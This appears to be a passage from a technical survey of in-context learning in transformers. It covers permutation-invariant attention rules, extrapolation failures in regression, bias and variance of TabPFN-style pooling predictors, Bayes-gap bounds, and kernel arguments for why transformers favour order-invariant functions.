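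Lutz and colleagues therefore trained a second network under a constraint. In every layer, on every pass through the network, they shuffled the coordinates and the classes at random, applied attention, and undid the shuffle before adding the result to the tokens:

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top$$

Here $Z_\ell$ holds the tokens as rows, and the random permutation $P_\ell$ acts on its columns. The permutation is new each time, so the layer can't rely on any particular column order, whereas the weights could simply compensate for a fixed permutation. After training, the permutations are no longer necessary because the weights work the same way under all of them.

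The query-key and value-output products, which alone determine a layer's output, have 100 entries each here. In the constrained network, four distinct values per matrix were enough to preserve the accuracy. One of the four was zero and another was almost fixed by the number of classes, which left two numbers, one for inputs and one for labels. Substituting them into attention gives an explicit rule for each layer. Token $j$ gives example $i$ the weight

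$$a_{ji} \propto \exp\left(\alpha\, x_j^\top x_i + \gamma\, y_j^\top y_i\right)$$

and then updates both its input and its label:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha' \sum_i a_{ji}\, x_i, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j + \gamma' \sum_i a_{ji}\, y_i$$

The label vectors in these formulas are centred, meaning their average over the classes has been subtracted. The four constants can differ between layers.

Suppose there is one input dimension and two classes, with an example of class A at 1, an example of class B at −1 and a query at 1. Suppose also that $\alpha$ makes the query give the examples weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and that both step sizes are 0.1. The query moves from 1 to 1.05, and its label entries, both initially 0, become 0.025 for A and −0.025 for B. In the next layer, both its position and its label make it attend more to class A. The examples move too. If $\gamma$ is large, each attends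 almost only to its own class, so they move to about 1.1 and −1.1, and the classes move further apart.

Lutz and colleagues compare the rule to mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves points toward a weighted average of their neighbours. Gradient descent on a linear classifier, by contrast, leaves the inputs where they are. Both ignore the order of the examples.

The regular weight pattern was found in the constrained network, and the constraint itself favours it, because a matrix that works the same way under every renumbering can have only a few distinct entries. The evidence that the unconstrained network follows the same rule comes from comparing the behaviour of the two. Lutz and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same prompts and measured how the class scores respond to small changes in the query and in each example. The correlation between the two kinds was above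 0.95 for changes in the query and about 0.8 for changes in individual examples, as high as between two unconstrained networks from different training runs. For different prompts, the correlations were near zero. The probabilities of the right class, averaged over five training runs, agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The extracted rule itself agrees less closely with the unconstrained network, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, down from about 0.96 before the last simplification. It captures most of what the network does but does not explain some of the difference between prompts.

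If the examples attract one another, as the rule implies, inputs without labels should also help to locate the classes. Lutz and colleagues tested this by training a network on prompts with classes set slightly further apart, 8 labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones. As they added unlabelled inputs, the network's accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 80%, while the accuracy of logistic regression, which can't use them, stayed flat. Replacing the unlabelled inputs with random noise removed the gain. When they retrained the constrained network on this task, or with 30% of the labels wrong, the same pattern of weights appeared.

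The theory behind the rule is narrower. Lutz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the query's lead for the right class grows exponentially with depth. One condition is that every example of the right class must match the query better than any other example does at the start. Few prompts with 64 random inputs and no gap between the classes will meet that condition.

### What happens when the coefficients grow

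An algorithm also implies how a transformer that carries it out should behave on prompts outside the training range. One gradient step from zero, ridge regression, least squares and kernel smoothing all predict a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Multiplying every label by ten therefore multiplies the prediction by ten and leaves the relative error unchanged. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) tested whether trained transformers have this property.

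They trained 12-layer transformers with softmax attention and a causal mask on noiseless polynomials, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. For straight lines, the squared error on new prompts from the same range was 0.000009. When the coefficients ranged up to 10, the error rose to 27, about three million times as much. The error of a kernel smoother rose about 120 times, close to the factor of 100 that scaling alone would produce. Least squares stayed exact. Polynomials of every degree up to six gave similar curves.

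The network did not learn a correct regression algorithm, and a limited output range doesn't explain its errors. Most transformers normalise the query's final vector before reading the prediction from it, which Naim and colleagues prove limits the output to a fixed range. But a network trained without this normalisation failed in the same way, with an error of 36. When the researchers multiplied the labels in a prompt, its predictions grew more slowly than the labels did.

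When the query moved far outside the training range, the first layer's attention concentrated on very few tokens, equivalent to about 1.8 equally weighted tokens. This measurement shifted the query's input but left the coefficients alone, so it bears only indirectly on the failure with large coefficients. Spreading the attention more evenly didn't help, either in a trained network or throughout training, which counts against concentration as the main cause. Replacing softmax with linear attention in the same design didn't help either.

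Training on a wider range of data helped with large coefficients. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 1.6 when the coefficients ranged up to 10, but its errors on small coefficients were much larger than the original network's. Training on the range −100 to 100 failed altogether.

These failures show that none of the algorithms in the opening table describes the networks on every kind of prompt, but they don't show what the networks compute instead. They also don't contradict the match with Newton's method that Fu and colleagues found, because a network can approximate an algorithm closely on the kind of prompts it trained on and differ from it on other kinds.

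Naim and colleagues then asked whether a stronger inductive bias would prevent the failure, and built two other networks. The first, a set regressor without any normalisation, is the uniform-attention model of Wakayama and Suzuki, with one network to encode the examples and another to predict from their average. The second is a hybrid in which a transformer sees only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. Ridge regression, built into the network as a formula, then fits the labels to these features. These are the squared errors for straight lines:

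| Largest coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Kernel smoothing | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Set regressor | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Ridge hybrid | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4 | 11 | 44 |

The last row follows from the distributions of the inputs and coefficients. With coefficients up to 10, the set regressor is hardly better than a network that ignores its prompt. Least squares for a line needs only the averages of $x$, $y$, $x^2$ and $xy$, so averaging doesn't cause this failure. The two learned parts of the network could have computed these averages and the formula that uses them. But training used only labels between −2 and 2, where many other functions give nearly the same predictions. Order invariance doesn't favour the one that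 also works for larger labels.

The hybrid's error grows about a hundredfold, as it should for an algorithm that scales with the labels. The hybrid scales this way by construction, because the labels enter only through the ridge formula. Naim and colleagues point out that in many applications nobody knows the right formula in advance. The hybrid also isn't permutation-invariant. Its transformer computes each input's features from that input and the ones before it, so reordering the examples can change the prediction.

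## How does the error of a pooling predictor fall as examples are added?

A pooling network accepts a context of any length, so a user can give it far more examples than it saw in any training prompt. Whether its predictions keep improving depends on two kinds of error, variance and bias. Suppose many people each collect $n$ examples of the same task and ask the network about the same query. The variance measures how much the network's predictions spread around their average, and the bias is the difference between that average and the true value. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Attention removes the variance as $n$ grows, whatever the network has learned, but it doesn't always remove the bias.

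### Transformers trained on simulated datasets

Much of the theory comes from work on prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022. These networks, usually transformers, are trained only on simulated datasets. A program draws a random task and then a dataset from that task, and the network learns to predict the label of one example from the others. The weights stay fixed after training. For example, a user can predict a patient's diagnosis by putting the records of patients with known diagnoses in the context and the new patient's record in the query.

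The program that draws the tasks acts as the prior. With enough simulated data and a flexible enough network, training leads to the Bayes predictor for that prior. Hollmann and colleagues applied this idea to classification on tables in 2022 with TabPFN. They limited its training to datasets of 1 to 1,023 rows because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. Its predictions still continued to improve on datasets with more than 1,000 rows.

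The Bayes predictor would improve too, but the network was not trained to match it at sizes absent from training. Nagler therefore sets the Bayesian motivation aside and treats the trained network as a fixed formula applied to $n$ examples, much like a kernel smoother with a preset width. He then studies how its variance and bias change as $n$ grows.

### Why the variance vanishes

Suppose that replacing any one of the $n$ examples changes the prediction $q$ by at most $L n^{-\alpha}$, for some constants $L$ and $\alpha$. A standard inequality, due to McDiarmid, then limits how often the prediction strays from its mean:

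$$\Pr\left(|q - \mathbb{E}[q]| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{L^2 n^{1-2\alpha}}\right)$$

Typical deviations are therefore no larger than about $n^{1/2-\alpha}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows if $\alpha$ is above 1/2. For a plain average of yes-or-no labels, one example can change the result by at most $1/n$, so $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The chance that the average is off by more than 0.1 is at most 27% with 100 examples and at most about 4 in a billion with 1,000.

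Softmax attention also has $\alpha = 1$. If all scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, their exponentials lie between $e^{-S}$ and $e^S$, so no example can have an attention weight above $e^{2S}/n$. With $S = 1$ and 1,000 examples, the largest possible weight is 0.74%. Nagler shows that the effect of one example stays proportional to $1/n$ through the rest of a one-layer transformer, including its feed-forward part and normalisation. The variance therefore falls at least as fast as $1/n$ for any fixed, bounded parameters, even random ones.

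The theorem describes the rate, and its constants are very loose. Nagler's proof allows scores up to 4, which bounds the largest weight by $e^8/n$, or about $2{,}981/n$. This bound is uninformative until the context has about 3,000 examples.

### Why a bias can remain

If two tasks agree near the query and differ elsewhere, the right prediction is the same for both. A predictor whose bias vanishes on both tasks must therefore end up with the same prediction from either task's examples, even though the labels far from the query differ. Nagler uses this observation to prove that, in the limit, only examples close to the query can affect the prediction if the bias vanishes for every task in a rich class and the predictor's sensitivity to single examples falls fast enough for its variance to vanish. Redrawing the labels of all the other examples from a different task would not change the prediction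 in the limit.

This locality is generally necessary but not sufficient, since a predictor that always answers 1/2 is also local. But it is unnecessary when the class of tasks is narrow. For example, if every task is a straight line, examples far from the query are still informative about it, and least squares uses them without bias.

A kernel smoother with a fixed width fails the condition. Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the labels are $y = x^2$, and the smoother averages all labels within 0.5 of the query. At the query 0, its prediction approaches 0.083 as examples are added, but the true value is 0. Averaging within 0.1 reduces the bias to 0.003 but uses only a tenth of the examples, which raises the variance. With $d$ features, the usual compromise is to shrink the width in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which makes the squared bias and the variance both fall as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$.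 With five features, halving the error takes 4.8 times as many examples, compared with twice as many if the error fell as $1/n$.

Softmax attention has no such adjustment. As the number of examples grows, the output of a head approaches an average of the value vectors under the distribution

$$g(z) = \frac{e^{s(z)}\, p(z)}{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{s}\right]}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the examples and $s(z)$ is the score of example $z$ for this query. Statisticians call $g$ an exponentially tilted version of $p$. It gives more probability to examples that match the query and less to the rest, but it never reduces the rest to zero.

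For example, let the inputs be standard normal numbers, with $s = x\,x_q$. The tilted density of the inputs is proportional to $e^{x x_q - x^2/2}$, which is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the query. However many examples there are, 32% of the weight stays on those more than one unit from the query. If the labels are $y = x^2$, the head returns $x_q^2 + 1$, so at the query 2 it gives 5 instead of 4. Later parts of the network could subtract the extra 1, but the same correction would create an error for the labels $y = x$, where the head already returns the right value.

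A network with several heads can do better. Each head measures similarity differently, and the rest of the network can learn which combinations of their outputs suit which data. Nagler compares this to a weighted mixture of fixed models in which the better models gain weight as evidence accumulates. The bias of such a mixture falls with $n$ even though no individual model improves. He expects the network's bias to fall this way only for context sizes like those in training, because training has not tuned the combination for larger ones.

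He tested both predictions on the released TabPFN. He simulated 500 datasets with five standard normal features and two classes, where the probability of the first class was $1/2 + \sin(x_1 + \dots + x_5)/2$, and measured bias and variance at 100 random queries. The variance fell as $1/n$. The squared bias fell until about $n = 1{,}000$ and then levelled off above zero. The theorems cover a single layer, so these results are evidence that they also describe a deeper network, though he tested only one target function. The bias stopped falling almost exactly at the largest dataset size used in training, which suggests that the training sizes determine where the improvement ends and that the fixed attention explains why it doesn't continue automatically.

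Nagler's remedy is to give the network only the examples nearest to each query as context, which requires no retraining. The number of examples kept grows more slowly than $n$, so the neighbourhood shrinks as $n$ grows. Within a small neighbourhood the target function is nearly flat, which makes it easy to approximate. In the test, the bias of this localised TabPFN continued to fall beyond 1,000 examples, and its variance was only slightly larger.

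One could also build the adjustment into attention. When key and query vectors have length one, softmax weights follow a bell curve, and scaling up all the scores narrows the curve. The usual rule for five features would require the scores to grow as $n^{2/9}$, or 4.6-fold between 1,000 and a million examples. Nagler suggests adapting the architecture in a similar way but doesn't develop a design.

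### Contexts of a million rows

Newer tabular models accept much longer contexts. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) is designed for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features, and its *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) raises the limits to a million rows and 6,000 features. The newer model has 220 million weights, compared with 26 million in the first TabPFN.

One of its changes affects how it compares examples by giving the network each cell's rank among the known rows of the same column, on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the cell's value. A skewed feature and its logarithm have the same ranks, so a few extreme values no longer squeeze all the others together. The rank is also a pooled summary that ignores the order of the rows. But adding more rows from the same distribution hardly changes it, so ranks alone don't make the model more local as the table grows.

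TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables. It also ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a broader benchmark, but ordinary feed-forward networks, tuned and trained on each table separately, still do best on tables with more than 100,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5 also had less of an advantage on larger tables. It beat XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, with default settings on every classification dataset of up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, but on only 87% of the larger ones.

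A remaining bias would produce this pattern, because a model that trains on the table itself can fit finer detail as rows accumulate. But the larger tables also differ from the smaller ones in other ways that could explain it. Prior Labs points out that many of BeyondArena's large tables require predictions for a later period than the training data. The tests compare overall accuracy and don't separate bias from variance, so they can't show whether bias is the cause.

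Nagler's remedy would also make it hard for these models to reuse computation between queries. TabPFN-3.5 can process the known rows once, store the results and then score each new row in well under a second. If every query had its own neighbourhood as context, the model would have to process each neighbourhood separately. But above about 128,000 rows, the computation needed to process them grows with the square of their number, so short contexts would save computation when there are only a few queries.

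### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

Bias and variance describe a predictor on one fixed task. Wakayama and Suzuki instead average over tasks, which lets them separate the error that better training could remove from the error that no training can. Let $f$ be the true value at the query, $M$ the model's prediction and $M_B$ the Bayes prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - M)^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(M - M_B)^2\right]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f - M_B)^2\right]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

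The cross term is zero because, for any given prompt, $M - M_B$ is a fixed number and $f - M_B$ averages to zero over the possible tasks.

The predictor that used only the last of three coin tosses had a mean squared error of 1/18. The Bayes predictor's error was 1/30, so the simpler predictor's Bayes gap is 1/45. A better model could close that gap, but only more tosses can reduce the Bayes predictor's error. For these coins, the posterior variance after $n$ tosses is $1/(6(n+2))$.

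If a long context determines the task almost completely, the posterior variance is close to zero, and any remaining bias is part of the Bayes gap. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on this gap applies only to prompts no longer than those in training, so it doesn't explain why TabPFN improved as its prompts grew beyond that length.

The bound is for their uniform-attention model, whose second network predicts from the query and the average code of the examples. Each code consists of $m$ positive numbers that sum to 1, so the average resembles a histogram of the examples with $m$ soft-edged bins. Training uses $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the expected Bayes gap, averaged over prompt lengths from 1 to $p$, is at most

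$$m^{-2r/(d+1)} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $r$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes prediction responds to small changes in the examples. The three terms have different sources:

- The first is the error from the width of the bins. An example has $d + 1$ entries, including its label, so $m$ bins have sides of about $m^{-1/(d+1)}$. Moving every example to the centre of its bin changes the Bayes prediction by about that length to the power $r$, and the error is squared.
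- The second is the cost of fitting a number of weights roughly proportional to $m$ to the $pN$ labels in the training data.
- The third reflects the number of tasks. All examples in a prompt share one task, so longer prompts can't fully make up for a small number of prompts.

More bins reduce the first term and increase the second. With the best choice of $m$, the bound becomes $(pN)^{-2r/(d+1+2r)} + 1/N$. For five features and $r = 1$, the first term of this bound is $(pN)^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much training data.

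The exponent depends on the size of one example, $d + 1$, rather than the size of the whole prompt, which is about $p$ times larger. Because the Bayes predictor is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't depend on the order of the examples, the second network can work from a histogram of fixed length, and longer prompts don't make the function harder to approximate.

Wakayama and Suzuki also show that when the inputs change between training and use, the Bayes gap grows by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The posterior variance depends only on the new distribution. The mismatch therefore affects only how closely the model imitates the Bayes predictor, and further training on suitable prompts could reduce this error.

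### Does the average need to know the number of examples?

A pure average is the same for one copy of an example as for two, although the correct predictions differ. Wakayama and Suzuki justify averaging in an appendix, where they show that the Bayes predictor depends on the examples only through their empirical distribution, which gives weight $1/n$ to each. This is true for any fixed $n$, but not for a single function used for every $n$, because the distribution contains only proportions and so doesn't determine $n$.

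The proof of the bound has the same limitation. It fixes $n$, assigns to each histogram the Bayes prediction for $n$ examples, and builds the second network to match. But the model uses the same second network at every length and doesn't pass $n$ to it. Wakayama and Suzuki mention when motivating the design that the average has a total of 1 at every length, but they don't discuss the loss of $n$ in their appendix. As written, the proof shows that a good network exists for each prompt length, but the theorem needs a single network that works for all lengths from 1 to $p$.

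Passing the number of examples to the second network would probably repair the argument. In practice the omission should matter mainly for short prompts, where the prior still has a strong influence.

### How quickly a prompt identifies the type of task

If training covers several types of task, the Bayes predictor has to infer the type as well as the particular function. Evidence about the type accumulates by multiplication. Suppose one type of coin comes up heads 80% of the time and another 20%, and both are equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Ten tosses with eight heads give odds of $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1.

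Wakayama and Suzuki prove a general version. Let $T$ be the number of types, $\pi$ the prior probability of the true one and $B$ a bound on the size of the functions' values. The posterior variance after $n$ examples is at most the minimax error for the true type, which is the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve if it were told the type, plus

$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, e^{-\Delta n/2} + (T-1)\,e^{-Cn}\right)$$

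The constant $\Delta$ is the smallest average amount by which an example lowers the log-odds of a wrong type, and $C$ also depends on how much this evidence fluctuates. Since both terms shrink exponentially, the number of examples needed to identify the type grows only logarithmically with the number of types.

The theorem assumes that every example, including the first, provides a minimum amount of evidence against each wrong type. This is a strong assumption for flexible types, which can fit the first few examples equally well. In the case they study in detail, linear functions against curved ones, Wakayama and Suzuki establish this minimum only after the prompt has enough examples to estimate the function reasonably well under either type.

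### Experiments with a GPT-2 transformer

To test the theory, Wakayama and Suzuki trained 12-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture but without positional encodings. Unlike the model in the theorem, these networks use softmax attention with a causal mask and receive inputs and labels as separate tokens. They aren't permutation-invariant by construction, and the mask can help them count their examples. The experiments therefore test whether the predicted pattern extends to a more ordinary transformer, not whether plain averaging is enough.

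There were two types of task, each with five features. Labels were a weighted sum of the features in one type and of their hyperbolic tangents (an S-shaped function) in the other, plus a little noise. A formula gives the exact Bayes prediction for these tasks, so the researchers could measure the Bayes gap directly. They varied the number of training prompts from 128 to 8,192 and the number of examples per prompt from 1 to 14. The gap generally fell as either number rose.

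Wakayama and Suzuki then fitted three laws to all the measurements together. A joint law of the form $a + b(pN)^{-\beta} + c/N$ had an $R^2$ of 0.912, compared with 0.030 for a law in $N$ alone and 0.016 for a law in $p$ alone. This is clear evidence that the error depends on both $p$ and $N$, but weaker evidence for the particular formula, because it was compared only with laws that left out one of the two variables. They don't claim that the fit confirms the constants or exponents of their bound.

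For the second part of the theory, they trained a network on 12.8 million prompts of 15 examples, which brought its Bayes gap below 0.01. Its error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor and, after three or four examples, was also close to that of an oracle, a Bayes predictor that is given the type. But the two types were easy to tell apart, because the regression weights were centred on 3 for one and on −3 for the other, so their labels usually had opposite signs for the same input. One or two examples would often reveal the type through these signs, without any need to distinguish a straight line from an S-shaped curve.

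A harder experiment added a third type and more noise. These are the mean squared errors at the lowest and highest noise levels:

| Noise | Examples | Probability on wrong types | Transformer | Bayes predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.814 | 1.738 | 1.136 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9.3% | 3.291 | 2.908 | 2.364 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.54% | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

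Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that about three examples are often enough to identify the task. The errors in the table do fall quickly, but three looks optimistic. At low noise, the Bayes predictor's error after five examples is still about eight times the oracle's, even though it puts only 0.1% of its probability on the wrong types on average. A few ambiguous prompts probably account for most of the difference, since confusing two types can produce a very large error. The transformer's error is 0.047 higher than the Bayes predictor's. This difference estimates its Bayes gap, the error due to imitating the Bayes predictor imperfectly. The gap is about 30% of the transformer's error after five examples, and better training could remove it without adding examples to the prompt.

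## Does training favour functions that ignore order?

Wakayama and Suzuki trained transformers that came close to the order-invariant Bayes predictor, although the models' causal mask allowed their predictions to depend on order. The training data may be enough to explain this, since training on millions of exchangeable prompts favours functions that ignore order. But the architecture may also help, if transformers learn symmetric functions more easily than others.

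A preference for functions that ignore order would be an inductive bias, not a limit on what the network can compute. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) proves that two attention layers with positional encodings can count which token has followed which, and these counts depend on order. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) proves that no transformer of fixed size can express every symmetric, or order-independent, function of sequences over six symbols. To find a bias, we have to compare how much training data a transformer needs to learn different functions that it can express.

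### A random network as a prior

Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, make this comparison for a simplified transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward part. Before training, its weights are random, so it computes a random function $f$. As the layers become infinitely wide, with infinitely many heads, the outputs for any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. Statisticians call such a random function a Gaussian process. Its average here is zero, so its covariance describes it completely:

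$$k(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\, f(Y)\right]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are input sequences, the average is over the random weights, and $k$ is the network's kernel. Training by gradient descent with the right amounts of random noise and weight decay gives the same result as Bayesian inference with this Gaussian process as the prior. The prior is then the network's inductive bias.

The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are functions that it only rescales:

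$$\mathbb{E}_Y\left[k(X, Y)\, \varphi_i(Y)\right] = \lambda_i\, \varphi_i(X)$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the random function's variation lies along $\varphi_i$. If it is zero, the network can't express $\varphi_i$ at all. Otherwise, after training on $N$ sequences, the network recovers on average a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2/N}$$

of the part of the target that lies along $\varphi_i$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the training noise. Lavie and colleagues call this fraction the learnability. It reaches one half at $N = \sigma^2/\lambda_i$, so a function with a tenth of the eigenvalue needs ten times as much data. Each of the $N$ samples is a whole training sequence, such as a full prompt, and not one example within a prompt.

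The network also has positional encodings. These start as random vectors, one for each position, drawn independently from the same distribution, and training then adjusts them. The output of any one random network therefore depends on the order of its input. But reordering $X$ and $Y$ in the same way leaves $k(X, Y)$ unchanged, because swapping the vectors of two positions gives an equally probable network. So the prior is symmetric across positions, except for the last token, where the network makes its prediction. Lavie and colleagues note that the trained network need not keep this symmetry.

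With linear attention, the kernel has an explicit formula that compares every token of $X$ with every token of $Y$. For 100 positions that makes 10,000 comparisons, and the positional encodings affect only the 100 between tokens in the same position. If the tokens are fair coin tosses, the number of heads has an eigenvalue about 50 times as large as that of any difference between positions, such as the first toss minus the second. The network can learn both, but it needs about 50 times as many sequences to learn the difference.

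### Families of functions that reorderings mix

A more general argument doesn't need the formula. If reordering also leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged, then reordering the inputs of an eigenfunction gives another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. For instance, some reordering turns the first toss minus the second into the third minus the seventh, so both are equally hard for the network to learn.

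Functions therefore fall into families. A family contains every reordered version and weighted sum of its members, and it can't be split into smaller families. Its dimension $d$ is the number of independent functions needed to build all the others. These $d$ functions have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of all functions add up to the average of $k(X, X)$, which Lavie and colleagues scale to 1, so an eigenvalue shared by $d$ functions can be at most $1/d$. Learning any of these functions then takes at least about $d\sigma^2$ sequences.

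With 100 positions and tokens that are 0 or 1, the smallest families are:

- **Fully symmetric functions**, such as the number of ones. Reordering leaves each of them unchanged, so each forms a family of dimension 1.
- **Differences between positions**, such as $x_1 - x_2$. These are the weighted sums whose weights add up to zero. We can choose 99 weights freely, and they determine the last one, so the dimension is 99.
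- **Products of two differences**, such as $(x_1 - x_2)(x_3 - x_4)$. There are 4,950 pairs of positions, and 100 of the combinations belong to the smaller families, which leaves 4,850.

The next family has dimension 156,750. In general, the dimension grows as the length of the sequence to the power of the number of differences. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound allows at most these learnabilities:

| Training sequences | Dimension 1 | Dimension 99 | Dimension 4,850 |
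|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

These are upper limits, and a symmetric function can fall far below its limit. For example, whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones doesn't depend on their order, but changing any one token changes the answer. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a result by Hahn and Rofin that transformers have difficulty learning functions this sensitive to their inputs. So the argument proves that strongly order-dependent functions are hard to learn, but not that symmetric ones are easy to learn.

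### Tests on simulated sequences and Wikipedia text

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose output depends on a state that the observer can't see. Their model alternates between two states, like two biased coins tossed in turn. Every sequence has new biases, and the network has to predict the next toss. Reordering the tosses in odd positions among themselves, or those in even positions, doesn't change the probability of a sequence, so the data have a large part of the full symmetry.

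With linear attention, the theory predicts that the number of training sequences needed grows in proportion to their length. Exact calculations for the infinitely wide network agreed with the predicted errors, including for coins outside the training range. A finite network trained by stochastic gradient descent on 8,000 sequences behaved much like the infinite one. It was trained on coins with a chance of heads below 0.4, and its predictions became slightly worse only when tested on coins with a chance of about 0.8.

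For softmax attention, they computed the kernel's eigenvalues without training a network. As the sequences grew longer, the eigenvalues of the symmetric functions stayed constant, and those of the next family fell in inverse proportion to the length. The bound doesn't allow either to shrink more slowly. They estimate that a softmax transformer can learn the coin task from a number of sequences that doesn't grow with length. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for each position, would need a number proportional to the length.

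Real language models differ from this one in ways that matter for the argument. The kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training, whereas real networks learn new features. The network here also has only one block. With a second block, a causal mask would make the prediction depend on order, and the prior would lose its symmetry. The argument also assumes that positional encodings are independent across positions. Sines and cosines give neighbouring positions similar vectors, so moving two neighbours far apart changes the kernel.

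The training data must be symmetric too, and Wikipedia text comes close by one measure. Lavie and colleagues examined about 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 101 tokens each from the WikiText-2 dataset. They measured how the positions of words correlate and separated the correlations by frequency, much as one separates a sound into tones. Frequency zero captures how often words occur in a passage, and the other frequencies capture where they occur. If order didn't matter, the table of correlations would be the same at every nonzero frequency. The tables they sampled at nonzero frequencies were very similar to one another and clearly different from the table at frequency zero. Tables from an artificial text, with words drawn at random in their usual proportions, were only slightly more similar to one another.

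This evidence is weaker than it seems. Every table includes the correlation of each word with itself in the same position, which depends only on how common the word is. Common words therefore make the tables similar even when word order matters a lot. The test also covers only pairs of tokens. Lavie and colleagues leave higher-order correlations to future work, although they note that a mechanism for in-context learning can appear at the next order.

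*Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (Lavie and Ringel, 2024) extends the bound to training data without the symmetry. The network trains on the real data, but Lavie and Ringel measure what it has learned on an artificial, symmetric distribution. If every training sequence has an even length and consists of one repeated token, the number of ones is always even, so a network that always answers "even" is right every time without having learned to tell even from odd. The bound limits how well the network learns the function itself, which can differ widely from its accuracy on the real data. By this measure, transformers need many samples to learn attention heads that copy an earlier token, and several simple forms of in-context learning require such heads.

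### How much data invariance saves

A bias toward symmetric functions is useful because fitting non-symmetric ones wastes data. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculate exactly how much error this adds in linear regression. Suppose each input is 100 independent standard normal numbers, the label is their sum plus noise with variance 1, and there are 201 training samples. Least squares fits 100 separate weights, and its expected squared error, beyond the noise in the label, is 1. Replacing every weight with the average of all 100 makes the predictor order-invariant and reduces this error to 0.01. The other 0.99 came from fitting noise in the 99 dimensions of differences between positions.

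Least squares doesn't favour equal weights, so it doesn't find the symmetry by itself. A transformer's kernel does favour symmetric functions, so enforcing the symmetry should help less. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) supports this for kernel ridge regression. Elesedy proves a lower bound on the benefit of averaging over reorderings. When the labels are noisy, one term in the bound is proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the functions that averaging removes. That term is small if the kernel already gives these functions little weight, though the actual benefit can exceed the bound.

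For smooth functions in general, *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) proves that invariance multiplies the effective number of samples by the number of transformations, and that no method can improve on the resulting rate. For ten interchangeable inputs, this factor is the number of possible orders, about 3.6 million. However, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches this factor only as the number of samples grows without limit. With less data, a learner can fit only simple functions, where symmetry removes fewer possibilities. In the linear example, symmetry reduces 100 weights to one, a factor of 100, although 100 numbers can be ordered in far more than 100 ways.

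Training on reordered copies of the data is another way to encourage invariance. Lyle and colleagues prove that such copies give a less noisy estimate of the error, but the copies don't guarantee an invariant function. In their experiments, invariance learned this way could fail on inputs unlike the training data.

### What trained transformers learn first

Small transformers often start by learning a function that ignores order, even when the task requires order. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to infer the probabilities from the context. In the sequence A B A B A B A, B makes up 3/7 of the tokens, or 43%. But B has followed A all three times, so the best estimate of the probability that B comes next is 80%,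 assuming every probability was equally likely at the start.

The networks first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from the overall token counts, and finally switched, quite suddenly, to counts of which token follows which. Attention was nearly uniform at the start of training, so the layers were already averaging over the context, which is enough to predict from overall counts. The final solution requires the first layer to attend to the previous token and the second layer to use the result, and each layer is of little use until the other has learned its part.

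The early solution also seems to delay the later one. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains for which the overall counts were useless, the networks learned the correct solution faster, even when tested on the original chains.

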